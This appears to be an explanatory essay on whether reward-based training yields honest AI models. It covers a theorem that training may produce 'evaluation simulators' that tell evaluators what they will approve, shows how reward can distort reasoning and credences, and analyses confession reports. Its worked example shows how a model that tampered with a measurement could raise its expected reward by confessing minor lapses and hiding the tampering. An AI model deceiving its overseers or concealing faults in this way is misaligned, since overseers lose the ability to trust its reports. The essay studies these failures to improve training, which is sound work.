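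This suggests training for honesty by rewarding true answers, but the reward comes from an evaluator, such as a human engineer who marks whether a model has correctly judged a piece of code. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will give the engineer's answer instead of its own. They call such a model an evaluation simulator.

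Their main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, for example on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The proof has four steps.

1. Consider two goals a model might acquire: giving the right answer, and giving the answer the evaluator will approve.
2. In training the evaluator is always right, so the same behaviour is best for both goals.
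3. On the subtle bug the evaluator is wrong, so the best behaviour differs.
4. A model that pursues approval everywhere is therefore optimal throughout training. If training may produce any optimal model, it may produce this one.

The argument extends to credences, though this extension is worked out here and does not come from the paper. Suppose training rewards the model with a quadratic score in which the evaluator's verdict sets x. The report with the highest expected score is then the model's probability that the evaluator will say there is oil. If the model's credence in oil at a site is 0.3, but a misleading instrument gives the evaluator a 90% chance of saying "oil", an honest model reports 0.3 and the simulator reports 0.9. The two models report the same number at every site where the evaluator is certain to be right.

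### Is training indifferent?

The abstract states that no training strategy using feedback on behaviour alone can produce an honest agent with certainty. The theorem also assumes that training is indifferent between fully capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. Under that assumption, the theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it does not establish how likely training is to produce a simulator.

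Real training algorithms start from a particular model and favor some solutions over others that fit the feedback equally well. One argument for optimism is that a language model has learned from the writing of many honest people, so training may only have to strengthen an honest way of answering that the model already has. But learning to predict text is largely learning to predict what people would write, which is also what an evaluation simulator does. We can't tell from the theorem which of these starting advantages is larger.

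Imperfect training also breaks the tie between an honest model and one that simulates the evaluator. Let e be the share of training questions on which the evaluator makes a predictable mistake, and s the share on which the simulator wrongly predicts the evaluator's verdict. An honest model that knows the right answers wins approval on 1 − e of the questions, and the simulator on 1 − s, so feedback favours honesty when s is larger than e. For example, let e be 0.5%. If the evaluator is hard to predict and s is 2%, the honest model wins approval 1.5 percentage points more often. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern and s is 0.1%, the simulator wins approval 0.4 points more often.

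Developers can raise s by varying the evaluators and hiding how they work. But s should fall as models improve, and a simulator loses little if it gives its own best answer whenever it is unsure of the evaluator. The theorem describes the limit where e and s are zero. Unpredictable mistakes matter less because they don't give the simulator an advantage.

Internal evidence could also distinguish an honest model from a simulator, since the two may compute different things even when they give the same answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which study a model's internal workings, to provide feedback. A probe used for this purpose needs to detect what the model believes rather than what a human would believe. If developers train the probe only on claims that humans have checked, the two coincide in every example, just as the goals of honesty and simulation did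 in the model's training. Herrmann and Levinstein's other standards can help here. An internal pattern is more likely to represent the model's own view if it holds across subjects and if altering it makes the model worse at tasks that depend on the facts themselves.

### Report, reasoning or belief

Reward can also act at several points between the evidence and the answer. In the system that learned to answer 0.4 where the evidence supports 0.3, training may have changed the final report or the starting credence, or it may have produced motivated reasoning, in which the model favours arguments for the conclusion that earned a reward. The table shows how one could tell these three possibilities apart, provided training has not changed how the model bets for a given credence.

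| What training changed | Stated at once | Stated after reasoning | Bet that wins 2 or loses 1, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final report | 0.4 | 0.4 | Refuses |
| The reasoning | 0.3 | 0.4 | Accepts |
| The starting credence | 0.4 | 0.4 | Accepts |

The separate signals for calibration and stated confidence make the first possibility plausible. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also cites 2026 work that identified circuits (small parts of a network with a particular function) that raise stated confidence in wrong answers. In the Qwen 2.5 runs where the model apparently misread the confidence scale, training had clearly not brought the reported confidence into line with the rest of the response.

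When a model reasons before giving a probability, reward can also affect which line of reasoning it writes. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five lines of reasoning about each case, then asked several times for a probability after each one. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from which line of reasoning the model had written. This is compatible with a stable prior if the probabilities from the different lines average to the model's starting credence.

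Reward could distort that average. Suppose half of a model's lines of reasoning about the well lead it to a credence of 0.2 and half to 0.4. If training rewards high reports and makes the second kind of reasoning three times as common as the first, the average rises from 0.30 to 0.35. Each report still matches the credence the model reached, so the model is truthful but its average credence is wrong, like the geologist who forgot unfavourable readings.

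The Martingale Score could miss this bias. If reasoning raised every credence by 0.05, the change would be perfectly predictable but would not depend on the starting credence, so the slope would be zero and the bias would appear in the line's intercept. A researcher looking for motivated reasoning would therefore need to compare average credences before and after reasoning, ideally on the same questions before and after training.

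Instructions can slant a model's reasoning. When He, Shirado and colleagues told GPT-4o to stick to its initial opinion, its score on forecasting questions rose from 0.002 to 0.090. This shows that the model can reason towards a conclusion, though it did so in response to a prompt rather than a reward.

Evidence that training changes the beliefs themselves is harder to interpret. Falck and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved less like Bayesian learners on coin tosses than the largest GPT-3 model did. They suggest that training to follow instructions may be the reason, but the models differ in other ways too. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions several times, choosing questions where ambiguity or indifference could not explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow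 data to study particular behaviours often did, including on questions about AI safety and about themselves.

Models that give incompatible answers to the same question may have no single belief about it, so it may be wrong to ask whether training changed their reports or their beliefs. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* concludes that many such models are broken and doubts that findings about them carry over to more realistic ones.

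### Rewarding an honesty report separately

If reward for a task distorts what a model says about its own work, developers can ask for a second report and reward it separately. OpenAI has tried this and calls the reports confessions. After finishing a task, the model lists the instructions, objectives and constraints it was under, says whether it complied with each, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A judge, usually another model, rewards the confession for being complete and accurate, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the model's reward for the task.

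Separating the rewards removes the equivalent of the geologist's bonus, since the model no longer gains by making its work sound better. A judge can also verify a fault the model confesses more easily than it can search the work for every possible fault. A model that isn't sure what the judge will notice may find it safest to admit everything.

The incentive to confess weakens when a fault is hard to see and hard to explain. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement, and the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model confesses, there is a 5% chance that the judge will misunderstand the explanation and mark it as inaccurate. If either failure lowers the reward by 1, concealment lowers it by 0.001 on average and confession lowers it by 0.05. The model therefore gets a higher reward on average if it confesses a few trivial lapses and omits the tampering.

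Developers could make the penalty for a concealed fault more than fifty times as large, or give a bonus for accurately admitting a serious fault. In this example a bonus of just over 0.05 is enough, but it has to be about 4 if the judge would understand only one explanation in five. The bonus must affect only how the model writes its confession. Otherwise the model could earn it by tampering and then confessing, much as the student earned more by choosing an answer she knew was wrong.

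OpenAI's researchers have also explored giving the judge more computing power than the model it judges. Another proposal is to set tasks with a hidden opportunity to cheat that the developers know about in advance, so that the judge can recognise an honest confession even when the cheating would otherwise be nearly impossible to detect. This adds training situations in which the judge is right, but there are still situations outside training in which it would be wrong, so the theorem of Friedl and colleagues still applies. Success depends on whether a model trained to confess planted faults also confesses faults that nobody planted. That seems more likely when the cheating is obvious and the model can't predict its judge than when the cheating is subtle and the model can.

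Confessions about credences are especially hard to check. A judge can rerun a test to find out whether a model tampered with it. But suppose two models both report 0.4, where the first believes 0.4 and the second believes 0.3 but has learned to add 0.1. Both can write in their confessions that they reported what they believe. To reward only the first, the judge would need to measure the models' credences through their bets, token probabilities or activations.
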